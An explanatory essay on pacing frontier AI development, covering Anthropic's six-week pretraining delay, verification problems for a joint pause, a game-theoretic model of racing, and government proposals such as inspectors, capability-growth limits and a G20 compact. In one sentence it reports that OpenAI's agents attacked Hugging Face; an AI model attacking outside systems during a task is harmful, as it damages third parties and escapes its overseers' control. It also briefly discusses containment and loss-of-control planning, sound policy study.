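In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

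In Lifland's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small probably because Anthropic's other R&D continues, so the company can keep improving its methods and use them when the run starts. The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger estimated effect because it applies to each new model.

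The delay could still be useful if Anthropic uses the time well. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models to projects that include alignment. The reassignment could matter more than the delay because it slows capability research and speeds up safety research, and it could continue past January.

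According to Stan, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September, about two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Companies can therefore stop large training runs when they choose to, even in a race. But neither company made its pause conditional on a rival doing the same, and neither pause bound other developers.

### Conditions for a joint pause

Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

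Detecting a secret training run is hard, and verifying that nobody is conducting one is harder. A missile silo is large and has one purpose, whereas a data centre training a successor model may look from outside much like one serving customers. The temptation to cheat is also very strong, because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Anthropic points out that countries have built verification systems before, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but that these took decades.

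Inspectors would have to find out what chips were calculating without learning the company's trade secrets. Small experiments would be even harder to monitor than large training runs. A developer could stop its large runs, spend the pause looking for better methods, and make rapid progress when the pause ended. An effective agreement would have to specify whether such research could continue.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. The AI Futures Project wants governments to go much further. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its proposal would slow research, require more openness from companies, and spread power among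 more companies and countries.

Amodei and Lifland disagree about whether to stop now. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause AI R&D as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If negotiations failed because China was determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, while Amodei seems to think that a domestic slowdown could be enough.

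### Conitzer's game

People often compare the race to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each developer does better by starting. Conitzer tests this comparison with a two-player game. Each player gains 1 from its own process and nothing from the other player's. Each process also does expected damage r to both players. The game is symmetric, so the table shows only one player's payoffs.

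| | r = 0.75, risks add up | r = 1.5, risks add up | r = 1.5, a single shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Only this player starts | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Only the other starts | −0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Neither starts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When r is 0.75 and the risks add up, a player does better by starting whatever the other does. Starting yields 0.25 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −0.5 instead of −0.75 if the other starts. Both therefore start and end up with −0.5, although they could have had 0 if both had held back. This Prisoner's Dilemma arises only when r is between 0.5 and 1. If r is below 0.5, both players gain when both start. If r is above 1, starting harms a player more than it benefits them, so both hold back without any agreement.

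The risks from two processes might not add together. If AI built this way will either end humanity or not, whoever builds it, then two processes are no more dangerous than one. In that case, when r is 1.5, restraint is stable as long as each player expects the other to hold back, because starting alone gives −0.5 instead of 0. Both players starting is also stable, because once one has started, the other faces the risk anyway and gets −0.5 by joining in instead of −1.5 by holding back.

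Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may do so because the other does. They might reach this point through habit if small candles had always been safe and only large ones were now on sale. Developers used to everyone pressing ahead could likewise carry on into something much more dangerous. Conitzer thinks the real risks probably add up, but only partly.

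The right remedy depends on which version is more accurate. With a single shared risk and r at 1.5, reliable verification could be enough, because neither player wants to start if it knows the other hasn't. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who knows the other has stopped still gains 0.25 by starting, so an agreement needs verification and either a penalty of more than 0.25 or the threat that the other player will notice and start too. Anthropic's promise to join a verified pause is therefore easiest to believe if Anthropic thinks r is above 1.

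The companies may also disagree about r, and a company that estimates r at 0.25 will start no matter what its rival does. The game counts only the damage to the two companies. Even if both would gain from starting, everyone else could lose, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the companies.

### Proposals for governments

To improve visibility, Chan and colleagues first suggest requiring companies to give governments and auditors standard reports on how much research AI does, the pace of progress, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI agents. Reports would also cover how a company decides to use AI more widely in its research, how it oversees that AI, and what has gone wrong. Governments could require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants.

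Chan and colleagues also ask governments to develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, such as making continued development conditional on safeguards, limiting how much capabilities can rise in a given period, and keeping some automated research systems on networks with no outside connection. To reduce the risk of war, states could share information about incidents, rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games, and negotiate agreements against destabilising uses of AI. They also want emergency plans for outcomes such as loss of control. They argue that governments must prepare these measures in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

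The SAFE AI Act, a draft American bill with one Republican backer, would turn some of these ideas into law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability could help in a Prisoner's Dilemma by reducing what a company gains by starting the loop, if the harm is small enough for the company to pay for and a court to assess.

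Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. AI Futures Project staff think the US government could already require American companies to slow down, and that this would take little time to set up. Rules under a new law would presumably be easier to enforce and harder to abuse, but they may take effect after the period they are meant to govern.

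Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed, and he thinks obeying the law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions. Liability matters for recursive self-improvement because legislators may choose the wrong measure, and a company that met every formal limit would still have a reason to avoid causing harm.

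On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, which sets out Andy Burnham's call for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to pursue a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States and China. But agreeing that people should stay in control is much easier than agreeing how to check that they do. Unless the compact defines oversight and specifies who may inspect a data centre, it will not meet Anthropic's conditions for a pause.

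### The case against limits

Slower AI progress could also slow progress in medicine and other sciences. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. This concern is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The potential delay is a much stronger argument against a long pause than against a wait of weeks. Limiting the use of AI to build better AI also wouldn't necessarily stop scientists from using existing models.

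Another objection is that limits may help developers who ignore them. If only careful companies slow down, the others can catch up, and Anthropic accepts that this could leave everyone less safe. Amodei worries particularly about authoritarian states getting ahead, and says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. That is a strong argument against one country pausing alone for years, but a weak one against a six-week delay or a short waiting period, which would use up only part of the lead.

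Governments could also abuse the power to impose limits. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Amodei would require a well-defined administrative process for blocking a model, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Such a process takes time, which would be a problem if a company were only weeks from using a dangerous model to build the next one.
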